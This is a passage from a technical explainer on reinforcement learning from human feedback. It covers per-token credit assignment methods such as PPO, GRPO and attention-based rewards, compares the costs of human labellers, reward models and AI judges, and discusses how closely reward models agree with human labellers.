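| Third | 0.1 | 0.6 (expected) | +0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 0.8 (actual) | +0.2 |

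The credits sum to 0.6, the final score minus the first prediction, because the predictions in between cancel. The second word becomes less likely even though the whole response scored well.

Because the predictions cancel in the total, a wrong one moves credit from one word to its neighbour. If the value function had predicted 0.4 after the second word instead of 0.1, that word would have received +0.1 and the third word only +0.2. The total would still be 0.6, so checking it would not reveal the error.

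PPO therefore usually blends these one-step credits with the ones that follow, a method called generalised advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda A_{t+1}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the credits are those in the table. With $\lambda = 1$, each word's credit is the final score minus the prediction just before it, which gives +0.6, +0.5, +0.7 and +0.2. A bad prediction then affects only one word, but each word's credit also depends on whatever happened to be written after it. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common setting, the credits are about +0.53, +0.46, +0.69 and +0.20. The second word now gets a sizeable positive credit, so PPO in practice distinguishes between words much less sharply than the table suggests.

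### How good are the predictions?

All of this requires the value function to be roughly right partway through a text. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested PPO's value networks on mathematics problems and found that they barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps.

Their replacement relies on a language model's ability to resume a text from any point. They gave the policy its own unfinished solution, sampled several endings and averaged the results. A step's credit is the change in this average from before the step to after it. With models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, this beat both standard PPO and methods that give every token the same credit. It reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, despite the extra sampling.

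Accurate credit assignment can help a lot, at least in mathematics. These experiments based the reward on a check of the final answer, and the gain might be smaller with a reward model that makes mistakes. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps hardly changed the chance of solving the problem. A typical response may therefore contain only a few steps that deserve credit, which gives an algorithm many chances to credit the wrong ones.

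### The same credit for every word

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the value function. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, gives two reasons. The value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token has a score.

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares their scores. Every token $t$ in response $i$ gets the same credit:

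$$A_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the four-word response scores 0.8 and the three others in its group score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so all four words of the first response get +1.6, including the second one. Every word of the response that scored 0.4 gets zero, and every word of the other two gets −0.8.

A group comparison suits reward models well because subtracting the group's mean removes the arbitrary offset that their training comparisons leave in the scores for each prompt. GRPO also needs less memory, since developers keep two copies of the network (the policy and the starting model) instead of three. But Lambert notes that it often needs far more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64, and its 7-billion-parameter model improved from 46.8% to 51.7% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems.

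Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in score. If four responses score 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51, their credits are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the same as if the gap were a hundred times larger. When responses are scored only as right or wrong, near-identical ones usually tie, and the group has no effect on training. Reward models rarely produce exact ties, so GRPO can train strongly on differences that are mostly noise.

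Giving every word in a response the same credit adds noise to training, which developers can reduce with more samples. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls this a "fundamental credit assignment failure", because if one correct step in the middle makes a response succeed, GRPO reinforces the preamble and the filler just as strongly. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) similarly argues that uniform credit can dilute the useful signal. "Failure" seems too strong for single responses, though, since Mishra and colleagues derive GRPO as the simple full-score method with a group average as its baseline, and that method's updates are right on average.

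In mathematics, process reward models offer a middle course by scoring each step of a solution. In *DeepSeekMath*, a version of GRPO gives each token credit equal to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps. In tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this worked better than scoring only the whole solution. According to *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), interest in the approach later declined because step-scoring models were less accurate and easier to exploit, while training on final answers alone was working very well.

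### Dividing the score without labels for the parts

Most writing has no steps that a labeller could mark right or wrong. Labellers only said which of two whole responses they preferred, so any way of dividing the score among a response's parts has to come from somewhere else.

#### Attention weights

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention weights. These are the weights that the model's last layer gives to earlier tokens when it processes the final one, and they set how much each token contributes to the final hidden state. If the four words have weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, a score of 0.8 becomes rewards of 0.08, 0.16, 0.48 and 0.08. PPO then runs as usual, with its value function. The rewards add up to the original score, so every finished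 response earns the same total as before and the best possible policy doesn't change. Real training runs stop short of that policy, so how the score is divided still affects the result.

On a dialogue task with a 7-billion-parameter policy, the method achieved an average reward of 6.55 during training, compared with 5.78 when the whole score went to the last token. An AI judge preferred the resulting policy's responses 69% of the time. Splitting the score evenly across all tokens, which adds no information about which words mattered, achieved 6.44. About 86% of the improvement in reward therefore came simply from spreading the score across tokens.

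Results on other tasks were mixed. For summaries, the three methods were about equal. For short film reviews, attention weights did best (8.32), followed by the standard method (7.21) and the even split (6.60). When the reviews had to be longer, standard training often collapsed, while both ways of spreading the reward stayed stable.

Attention weights are never negative, so every word in a response gets a reward of the same sign, a limitation Chan and colleagues acknowledge. In a response that scores 0.8, even a word that makes it worse gets a positive reward.

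The sign also depends on where developers arbitrarily set zero. Subtracting 1 from every score wouldn't change how the reward model ranks responses, but the example response would then score −0.2. The word with 60% of the attention would go from the largest reward, 0.48, to the largest penalty, −0.12. It's hard to see how both could fairly measure what that word contributed.

#### Sentence scores learned from whole-response labels

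Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, change the reward model itself. A separate program splits the response into $n$ sentences. The reward model computes a score $s_i$ at the end of each sentence, and a sentence's reward is the change in score since the previous one. The score for the whole response is a weighted sum:

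$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

If all the weights equalled some $w$, the middle scores would cancel, as the predictions did in the four-word example, leaving $w(s_n - s_0)$. The starting score $s_0$ depends only on the prompt, so it would also cancel when comparing responses to the same prompt, and the result would be an ordinary reward model. The method therefore needs unequal weights, which a small attention layer learns. The weights and sentence scores are trained together on comparisons of whole responses.

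The new reward model scored 2.7% higher on RewardBench than a standard one trained on the same data. The team then used each to train a 3-billion-parameter policy and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 compare their responses. The policy trained with sentence rewards won 58.5% of the time. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and after a statistical adjustment for length the win rate fell to 51.4%, which is hard to tell from a tie on 805 prompts.

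Another of the team's comparisons tests credit assignment better, because both policies used the same sentence-level reward model. One received a reward for each sentence, while the other received the weighted sum of those rewards as a single score. The policy rewarded for each sentence won 55.8% of the time, or 53.4% after the length adjustment, so separate rewards seem to have helped a little.

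#### Token scores learned from edits

Xu and colleagues collected data that shows which words matter. They had the language model Claude 2 improve the less-preferred response in each pair with as few changes as possible. Their reward model scores every token and averages the scores. The original and edited versions share most of their words, so training concentrates on the words that changed.

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with standard PPO won 46.5% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model, as judged by an AI. Training with the edited data and token rewards raised this to 51.6%, but training with the edited data and an ordinary whole-text score raised it to 51.2%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from better data, and with a margin of error of 1.8 points, there is no clear sign that token rewards improved the final policy. They may have made training faster, since PPO reached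 its best performance in two hours instead of four.

#### Sentences first, then tokens

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reward model unchanged and divides its score in two stages. The first stage replaces each sentence with several alternatives and uses the resulting changes in score to estimate how much the sentence matters. A formula from bargaining theory then turns these estimates into shares of the score, which keeps a single striking sentence from taking nearly all of it. In the second stage, a small network trained alongside the policy divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

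The team compared this with standard RLHF, using a 9-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini judged the two-stage policy's responses better about 53% of the time and the standard policy's better 36.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Against Chan and colleagues' attention method, the figures were 51.5% and 38%. Rewriting every sentence several times and scoring each version takes extra computation.

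Chen and colleagues argue that sentences are the natural unit for dividing the score, because people judge whole claims and instructions, and that finer division amplifies noise. Their stability tests partly support this. With aggressive training settings, a version that refined only the token shares was more likely to become unstable early than one that divided the score only by sentence.

The preference results fit the argument less well. The full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, a wider margin than it had over standard RLHF. The token-only version came closest to the full method, winning 41.6% of the verdicts against it, and finished training with a higher reward than the sentence-only version. Using sentences may make training steadier without making the final policy much better.

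### Faster learning or more errors?

The evidence that finer rewards speed up training is stronger than the evidence that any particular way of dividing the score is correct. Attention weights, edit-based token scores and averaging over sampled endings each cut training time or steps by half or more in at least one experiment. But dividing the score evenly shows that a reward can be useful to PPO without identifying the important words. Such a reward may help simply by giving the value function an easier target than one number at the end.

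Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Segment-level Reward*, express the dispute as a formula. Suppose training divides the response into $m$ pieces $P_1, \dots, P_m$ and gives every token in piece $P_j$ the same reward $v_j$, while the token's true reward is $u_t$. The total error is roughly

$$\text{error} \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m}\,\sum_{t \in P_j}(v_j - u_t)^2 \;+\; m\,c^2$$

The first term is the error from treating good and bad tokens in the same piece alike, and it shrinks as the pieces get smaller. The second is random noise, with variance $c^2$ per piece, and it grows with the number of pieces. Whether it is better to score the whole text once or to score every token therefore depends on how noisy the scores for small pieces are.

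Token rewards seem to be very noisy. Li and colleagues report that the variance of these rewards is often 10 to 100 times that of whole-response rewards. They also found that scoring step by step works in mathematics but was less accurate than scoring the whole response on general tasks such as writing articles. Their method splits the response wherever the token scores jump, then trains only on pieces whose score has the same sign as the whole response's score. It raised the policy's win rate by about 10% in comparisons judged by three people and GPT-4.

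Translation allows a more direct test of whether inferred credit is right. In *MT-RewardTree*, Feng, Ren and colleagues (2025) built pairs of translations that were identical up to some point and then differed in the next token. They judged each token by completing the translation from it several times and averaging an automatic quality score. A model trained only on pairs of whole translations picked the better token 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on pairs that differed at a single token raised this to 66.0%. The labels came from software, not translators, but the result suggests that whole-text comparisons contain only weak information about individual words.

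The clearest failures come from using an ordinary reward model's scores for unfinished text to assign credit. *RED* (2024) proposes crediting each token with the change it makes in the reward model's running score, with no retraining. But these running scores are uninformative, as the previous section described. In the summary ending "leave me alone?", this rule would credit the question mark with 2.07 points, about as much as the word "alone".

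Qiu and colleagues tested the same idea one sentence at a time, by taking differences in a standard reward model's running score. The policy trained this way did worse than one trained on the undivided score. It lost to Qiu and colleagues' own policy 76.5% of the time, while the policy trained on the undivided score lost 58.5%.

Recent methods are more cautious and keep part of the credit uniform. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), which deals with training on several rewards at once, each token's credit is multiplied by

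$$w_t = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}$$

Here $q_t$ is the token's estimated relevance to the reward, $\bar q$ is the average relevance across the response, and $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient here) is the share of the credit that depends on relevance. At $\beta = 0.5$, a token with twice the average relevance gets 1.5 times the uniform credit, and an irrelevant one gets half. $\beta$ starts at zero and rises gradually during training. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies a similar safeguard to the steps of a solution. It gives the most influential tokens more of the step's reward or penalty, but every token in the step still gets a baseline from the step's own score.

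## What does a judgement cost from a person, a reward model and an AI judge?

A person's millionth judgement costs about as much as the first. With a reward model, nearly all the spending comes before the first score, on labels, training runs and researchers' time, and each further score costs a small fraction of a cent. An AI judge (a general language model prompted to compare or grade responses) needs less preparation, but every judgement adds a computing cost. The cheapest option therefore depends mostly on how many judgements a project needs.

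### What it took to build an early reward model

The fixed cost in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project went to paying labellers, who spent thousands of hours on 64,832 comparisons. Even 2,000 hours would mean almost two minutes per comparison, far longer than Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed for a pair of video clips. The labellers had to read the texts and also write down, before seeing the post, what they understood each summary to mean. They earned an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished.

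The labelling also took a lot of the researchers' time. They compared many summaries themselves before writing the instructions, built their own labelling website, paid new labellers to go through training, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. They then answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements by video. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement but meant paying several people for the same comparison.

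The other large cost was computing. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days, during which it wrote 1 million summaries for the reward model to score. At $4.10 per GPU-hour, a later rental price for an Nvidia A100, that would cost about $31,000. The policy has to write the summaries and learn from them whoever judges them, so this cost hardly affects the choice between judges.

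### What one more judgement costs

The prices in the following illustration come from different studies, so it gives orders of magnitude and not a real budget.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of human judgements from the 2023 list price of Google Cloud's labelling service, which was $90 to $129 per 1,000 units of 50 words. A Reddit post and two summaries average 304 words, so one comparison costs $0.67 and 64,832 comparisons cost about $43,000. If the work takes 2,000 to 4,000 hours, that is $11 to $22 an hour, so the estimate is at least plausible.

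In *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024) calculated that scoring with a reward model costs $0.000134 per sample. They scored 1,530 samples in three minutes on one A100 GPU, which they priced at one eighth of the $32.77 an hour that Amazon charged for a machine with eight. They don't name the reward model in the calculation, but the accuracies listed beside the costs match those of the paper's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A "sample" may mean a pair of responses, in which case each text costs half as much.

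At these prices, 1 million human judgements cost $670,000 and 1 million reward-model scores cost about $134, a ratio of 5,000 to 1. That ratio slightly exaggerates the gap, because a person who compares two summaries judges both. People could in principle judge 1 million summaries in 500,000 comparisons, for $335,000.

Fitting the reward model is also cheap once the labels exist. Training on a summary takes roughly three times as much computing as scoring it, and one pass through 64,832 comparisons covers about 130,000 summaries, so a single fit would cost around $50. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds. Seven learning rates with ten seeds each would make 70 fits, which would cost less than $4,000, under a tenth of the price of the labels.

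A reward model is also faster than a person. At two minutes per comparison, a million judgements would take one person more than 15 years of full-time work, while the reward model would take about 33 hours on one GPU. More labellers would shorten this, but reinforcement learning has to wait for each batch of scores before updating the policy. Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy trained on 256 summaries at a time, so a million judgements would make about 3,900 batches. If a large team of labellers took one hour over each batch and worked in shifts around the clock, the run would last more than five months.

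### The break-even point

Suppose a human judgement costs $c_h$, a reward-model score costs $c_r$, and building the reward model costs $F$. For $N$ judgements, people cost $c_h N$ and the reward model costs $F + c_r N$. The two are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{F}{c_h - c_r}$$

Most of $F$ is itself human judgements. If the developer buys $n$ labels at the same price $c_h$ and spends $T$ on everything else, then

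$$N^* = \frac{n\,c_h + T}{c_h - c_r} \approx n + \frac{T}{c_h}$$

The approximation holds because $c_r$ is tiny. With 64,832 labels at $0.67 each and no other costs, the break-even point is 64,845 judgements, only 13 more than the number of labels. The price of a label barely affects the break-even point, because a higher price makes both options more expensive.

The price of labels matters more once other costs are included. Suppose training and researchers' time add $50,000. At $0.67 per judgement, this raises the break-even point to about 140,000 judgements. If people charged only $0.083, a price from a 2026 study discussed below, it would rise to about 670,000, because each judgement made by the model would save less money. A single training run with a million scores would still make the reward model cheaper.

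A reward model trained on more labels has to replace more human judgements before it saves money. The 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would have cost about $940,000 at $0.67 each, and the reward models would have had to replace at least 1.4 million human judgements to recover that sum. That isn't many for a large developer. Best-of-N sampling with 10 to 30 responses per prompt, the range Meta typically used for Llama 3, reaches 1.4 million judgements after about 47,000 to 140,000 prompts.

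### Letting an AI judge do the labelling

Labels account for so much of the cost that the obvious way to save money is to have a language model supply them. This method, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), keeps the reward model but replaces the human labellers. Lee and colleagues compared it directly with the version with human labellers, using Google's PaLM 2 Large as the AI labeller and much smaller PaLM 2 models as the policy and reward model.

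For each pair of summaries, the team gave the AI judge a description of what makes a summary good, the post and both candidates, and asked it to explain which was better. They then included this explanation in a second prompt and asked the judge to answer "1" or "2". They recorded the probability of each answer, so a label could be 0.6 to 0.4 instead of a plain choice, and trained the reward model to reproduce these probabilities.

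The order of the candidates affected the verdict. When the team swapped them, PaLM 2 Large still picked the same position for 18% of pairs, and the smallest PaLM 2 model for 56%. The team therefore ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, which doubled the cost.

Each run used about 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. PaLM 2 did the labelling, but with GPT-4's 2023 prices as a stand-in, two runs cost 5.7 cents. The paper rounds this to $0.06, less than a tenth of the $0.67 for a person. Labelling 64,832 pairs would cost about $3,700 with the model instead of $43,000 with people.

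The saving is only worth having if the resulting policy is equally good. Lee and colleagues had people rank responses from the different policies, with three raters for each of about 2,000 test items. The table shows how often people preferred the first policy in each row to the second. The figures in brackets are statistically adjusted for length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
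| AI-labelled against starting policy | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human-labelled against starting policy | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-labelled against human-labelled | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

None of the differences between AI and human labels in the unadjusted figures is statistically significant. In a separate test on harmful requests, people rated 88% of responses from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting policy.

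So the cheaper labels did about as well on two tasks and better on the third. The evidence is fairly strong for short summaries and ordinary chat, where the policies were small and the labelling model was much larger. It is weaker for a developer training a frontier model, who may have no stronger model to do the labelling.

Combining human and AI labels didn't help. With a reward model trained on both kinds of label for summaries, the resulting policy beat the starting one 71% of the time, against 74% with human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant. In this experiment, a team that had already paid for human labels would have gained nothing by adding cheap AI labels.

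#### Cheaper and more expensive AI judges

Lee and colleagues also tried a labelling model no larger than the policy. People preferred the resulting summaries to those from the starting policy 68% of the time. The rate with the large labeller was 71%, which was not significantly higher, even though the large labeller agreed with human labels much more often.

Spending more per label had mixed results. Detailed instructions and a written explanation improved on a basic prompt, and people preferred the resulting policy's summaries 59% of the time (55% after the length adjustment). But sampling 16 explanations per ordering and averaging the verdicts made the labels match human choices less well. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, this sampling would have cost about $0.91 per comparison, more than paying a person.

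The last variant had no reward model at all. The small PaLM 2 model graded each response from 1 to 10 while the policy was training, and the reward was the average grade, weighted by the probability of each:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid x,y)$$

The team then rescaled it to between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting summaries 74% of the time over the starting policy's, and 60% of the time (56% after the length adjustment) over those from a policy whose reward model had learned from the same small model's labels.

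A small AI judge that reads a response once and gives only a grade does nearly the same amount of computing as a reward model of the same size, apart from processing a longer prompt. AI judges usually cost more than reward models because they are larger, write explanations, and read each pair of responses twice.

### How falling prices change the comparison

AI prices have dropped since the RLAIF estimate. Huang, Fan and colleagues list GPT-4o at $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At those prices, Lee and colleagues' labelling job would cost about $0.0054 per comparison, roughly a tenth of the GPT-4 figure. Huang, Fan and colleagues' own GPT-4o labels cost more, $0.0135 by their estimate (though their formula gives $0.0141), because they had the model grade each of the two responses three times.

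A reward model built on $43,000 of human labels becomes cheaper than GPT-4, at 2023 prices, after about 760,000 judgements, which is fewer than one of Stiennon and colleagues' training runs used. It becomes cheaper than GPT-4o only after 8.3 million judgements, or more than eight such runs. Many projects never need that many, so an AI judge costs them less than a reward model trained on human labels.

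For a reward model trained on AI labels, the engineer's salary matters more than the cost of the labels. At GPT-4o's prices, 64,832 labels cost about $350, which the reward model recovers after roughly 66,000 judgements. Each $1,000 of staff time spent on set-up adds about 190,000 judgements to the break-even point.

#### Two studies from 2026

The most recent prices come from studies that sorted short texts into categories, which is easier and quicker than comparing two long answers. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) looked for hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments with a median length of 14 words. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about $0.001 each. Workers on the crowdwork site Prolific labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or $0.083 each.

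The $416 for human labels paid for 8,150 separate judgements, at about $0.05 each, because several people labelled some of the comments. The six annotators worked a total of 26 paid hours, which is under 12 seconds per judgement, at £9 an hour plus a platform fee of one third. The $416 also seems to leave out any pay for two people who failed the qualification test.

Hakimi and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the labels, much as a developer would train a reward model. The classifiers trained on $28 worth of GPT-5.2 labels did better than those trained on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316. That result depended on splitting the task into two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrays them negatively. The team had designed these questions for the human annotators after a pilot with a single question produced little agreement. Neither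 set of figures includes the cost of that design work.

The price of a human judgement varies a lot, even for short texts. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. Crowdworkers earned £15 an hour and cost $0.41 per example, five times Hakimi and colleagues' price. Hartmann's task took longer, at one to two hours per 100 examples, and paid more per hour. Hartmann also mentions a 2026 study by Morin and Marttinen Larsson that used GPT-5 to label over 140,000 lines of text and spent $104 on fees. If the fees covered every line, each label cost less than a tenth of a cent.

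| Judge | Task | Each | Per million | Prices from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Compare two summaries | $0.67 | $670,000 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Compare two summaries | $0.057 | $57,000 | Lee and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Compare two summaries | $0.0054 | $5,400 | Huang, Fan and colleagues |
| Crowdworker | Classify a pronoun | $0.41 | $410,000 | Hartmann |
| Crowdworkers | Classify a short comment | $0.083 | $83,000 | Hakimi and colleagues |
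| GPT-5.2 | Classify a short comment | $0.001 | $1,000 | Hakimi and colleagues |
| Reward model | Score a response | $0.00013 | $134 | Huang, Fan and colleagues |

GPT-5.2's price per label is only about eight times the reward model's price per score, but the comments were much shorter than the conversations that the reward model scored. Length affects every price in the table. Two responses of 3,000 tokens each together contain about 4,500 words, and paying a person to compare them would cost about $10 at Google Cloud's list price. GPT-4o could read them in both orders for about three cents.

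Judgements from experts cost even more. A doctor who earns $100 an hour and needs ten minutes to compare two answers costs about $17 per comparison. A thousand of these comparisons would cost about $17,000, more than a third of the cost of Stiennon and colleagues' whole dataset at $0.67 per comparison.

### What the price of a label leaves out

#### Work that nobody can use

Buyers often pay for labels they then throw away. Hartmann kept only the more accurate half of the annotators who passed an attention check. This excluded 23 of 41 crowdworkers and raised the cost of crowdworkers' labels from $40.98 to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The cost for local students, $68.75 per 100, isn't comparable with the $93.33 because it covers all seven students, and only two of them passed the same selection.

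The ranking also depends on which labels count as useful. With all the crowdworkers kept, Hartmann puts the cost of 100 correct answers at $59.82 for crowdworkers and $85.13 for students. The weaker labels may be worth keeping for training a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve their reward model.

Many projects also collect several judgements for each label. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026) had three students label each sentence in a dataset of German restaurant reviews and took the majority view. They did much the same with a language model, running it five times per sentence with 30 worked examples in the prompt. Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Three labels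 per comparison would have matched the researchers' own choices more often, but would have raised the illustrative bill from $43,000 to $130,000.

#### Contracts

Large developers usually buy preference labels through specialist companies. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. The labels typically arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard more of the early batches while the two sides work out the instructions. Buyers aim to see a clear improvement in the model by the fourth or fifth week. A team that is new to the process may miss this target and have to keep collecting labels for responses from a model it has little confidence in.

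The buyer also needs training code, evaluations and staff ready before the first batch arrives, or the labels go out of date before they are used. Labelling companies schedule their workforces weeks ahead, so the buyer can't easily postpone. Lambert says that some of these companies have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action. He thinks it likely that developers have spent millions of dollars on labels that never contributed to a final model.

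A reward model could still be worth a $500,000 contract. If the alternative were human judgements at $0.67 each, the contract would pay for itself after about 750,000 judgements, fewer than in one run of a million scores. If the alternative were GPT-4o at $0.0054 per comparison, it would take about 95 million comparisons to break even.

#### Labels go out of date

The break-even formula treats labels as a one-time purchase, but a reward model needs new ones as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" when it has fallen behind the policy. One advantage of their version without a reward model is that the AI judge doesn't rely on labels from an earlier policy.

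Stiennon and colleagues kept buying labels throughout their project. By their count, they trained four successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and nearly 65,000 comparisons. More than a fifth of the final set involved at least one summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. The last round added about 17,600 comparisons, which would cost $11,800 at $0.67 each or about $94 at GPT-4o's prices. Old labels stayed in the training set, so each update cost much less than starting again.

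#### Hidden costs of AI judges

AI prices leave out some costs too. Someone has to write the prompt and check the verdicts, usually against human labels. Hakimi and colleagues paid several people to label each of 1,200 comments to test their classifiers, and still consider people essential for evaluation. Hartmann declines to give a price for AI labels, arguing that AI companies sell at a considerable loss and that fees don't reflect the energy and other resources used. If prices rose to cover costs, AI labels would probably still be much cheaper than human ones, which currently cost about 80 times as much for short comments.

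Many teams new to RLHF already skip human labels and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, according to Lambert. Lambert also reports that AI preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but that the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Switching would save these laboratories money, so they presumably think human labels contain something that AI labels lack.

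## How closely do reward models agree with the people they imitate?

People often disagree about which of two texts is better, so no reward model can match every labeller. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, two labellers comparing the same pair of summaries agreed 72% of the time. The labellers that Ouyang and colleagues hired for InstructGPT agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A reward model that matches 72% of labels therefore does about as well as another labeller would.

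### How often people agree

Agreement varies widely around these averages. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, re-examined the Reddit summaries and found one pair that split its labellers 11 to 11 and another on which all 22 made the same choice. Stiennon and colleagues put agreement at about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, and about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same trained policy, which is also the kind of comparison a reward model has to make when it is used to train a policy.

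On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers, who wrote the instructions, agreed with one another only 73% of the time on the same set. When they discussed comparisons first, their agreement rose to about 95%. Much of the disagreement over summaries therefore seems to come from missed details that a colleague can point out, although people also give way to each other in discussion. Disagreements about politics or personal advice may be harder to resolve this way.

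A high agreement rate doesn't prove that labellers are good. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group without a screening test, and these labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did. The second group may have judged easier pairs.

### The best possible score

Suppose that labellers share a view of which response is better in each pair, and that each labeller independently picks that response with probability $p$. Two labellers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

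$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

With $a = 0.72$, the square root is 0.66 and $p$ is 0.83, so each labeller matches the shared view about 83% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better response would also match about 83% of single labels, because the labellers got the other 17% wrong. A reward model that scores 72% therefore matches single labels as often as another labeller does, but could still gain 11 points.

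This calculation assumes that every pair is equally difficult, but the 11–11 and 0–22 votes show that difficulty varies. At the opposite extreme, labellers would be unanimous on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the other 56%. They would still agree 72% of the time (44% plus half of 56%), but nobody could predict their labels more than 72% of the time. For any mixture of easy and hard pairs with this agreement rate, the ceiling on accuracy is between 72% and 83%.

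Majority votes help to estimate the ceiling on agreement. If labellers disagreed only because they chose at random on some pairs, an outsider would agree with the majority of three labellers no more often than with one, and the ceiling would be 72%. If their errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, the majority would match the shared view 92% of the time and agree with an equally accurate outsider 78% of the time, and the ceiling would be 83%. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, so the ceiling for their data is probably closer to 83% than to 72%.

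The assumption that labellers share a single view is harder to check. If half of them like brief answers and half like detailed ones, no single score can satisfy both halves. Labellers can also share a mistake, and a reward model that copies it is counted as accurate. The 83% figure is therefore a limit on how well labels can be predicted, and is only weak evidence of how good the preferred texts are.

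### Early reward models equalled one labeller

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on several sets of summaries. Both summaries in each pair came from the same model, so the reward model couldn't do well just by favouring the better model. The panel in the table is the majority view of several other labellers. The reward model has 6.7 billion parameters.

| Source of the summaries | Two labellers | Labeller and panel | Labeller and reward model |
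|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, small model before reinforcement learning | 68.6% | 74.4% | 70.8% |
| Reddit, large model before reinforcement learning | 70.8% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Reddit, large model after reinforcement learning | 60.4% | 66.0% | 62.3% |
| News articles | 66.9% | 74.5% | 66.5% |

The reward model did about as well as a single labeller in every row, and the panel did better than both. The human figures in the last two rows are imprecise, with standard errors of 4 to 8 points. Agreement was lowest after reinforcement learning for both people and the reward model, presumably because the trained policy's summaries were more similar in quality.

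Always picking the longer news summary would have matched labellers 62.4% of the time, only four points less than the reward model, which had trained on Reddit posts alone. On the first set of Reddit summaries, the same rule scored 54.4%, and the reward model's lead was much larger.

Equal accuracy also doesn't make a reward model equivalent to a labeller, because reward models make many of the same mistakes as each other. On the first set, the large reward model and a smaller one agreed 78.8% of the time. The formula above implies that they matched the labellers' shared view about 84% and 76% of the time, so they would have agreed only about 68% of the time if their errors were unrelated. Some of the excess may come from pairs that are hard for everyone, but the two models had also learned from the same labels. Adding a second reward model trained on the same data therefore probably cancels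 fewer errors than adding a second labeller.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a reward model had learned the habits of particular labellers. They divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this for each group with three random seeds. The models matched 72.4% of choices by labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out, so most of what they learned applied to other people hired in the same way.

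### What more data and larger models add

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

At these rates, raising accuracy from 72% to 83% would take ten doublings of the data alone, to about 66 million comparisons, or six doublings of model size alone, to about 430 billion parameters. Both real figures would be higher, because gains have to shrink as accuracy nears the ceiling. Increasing model size is easier for a developer with enough computing power, because a larger model can learn from labels the developer already owns.

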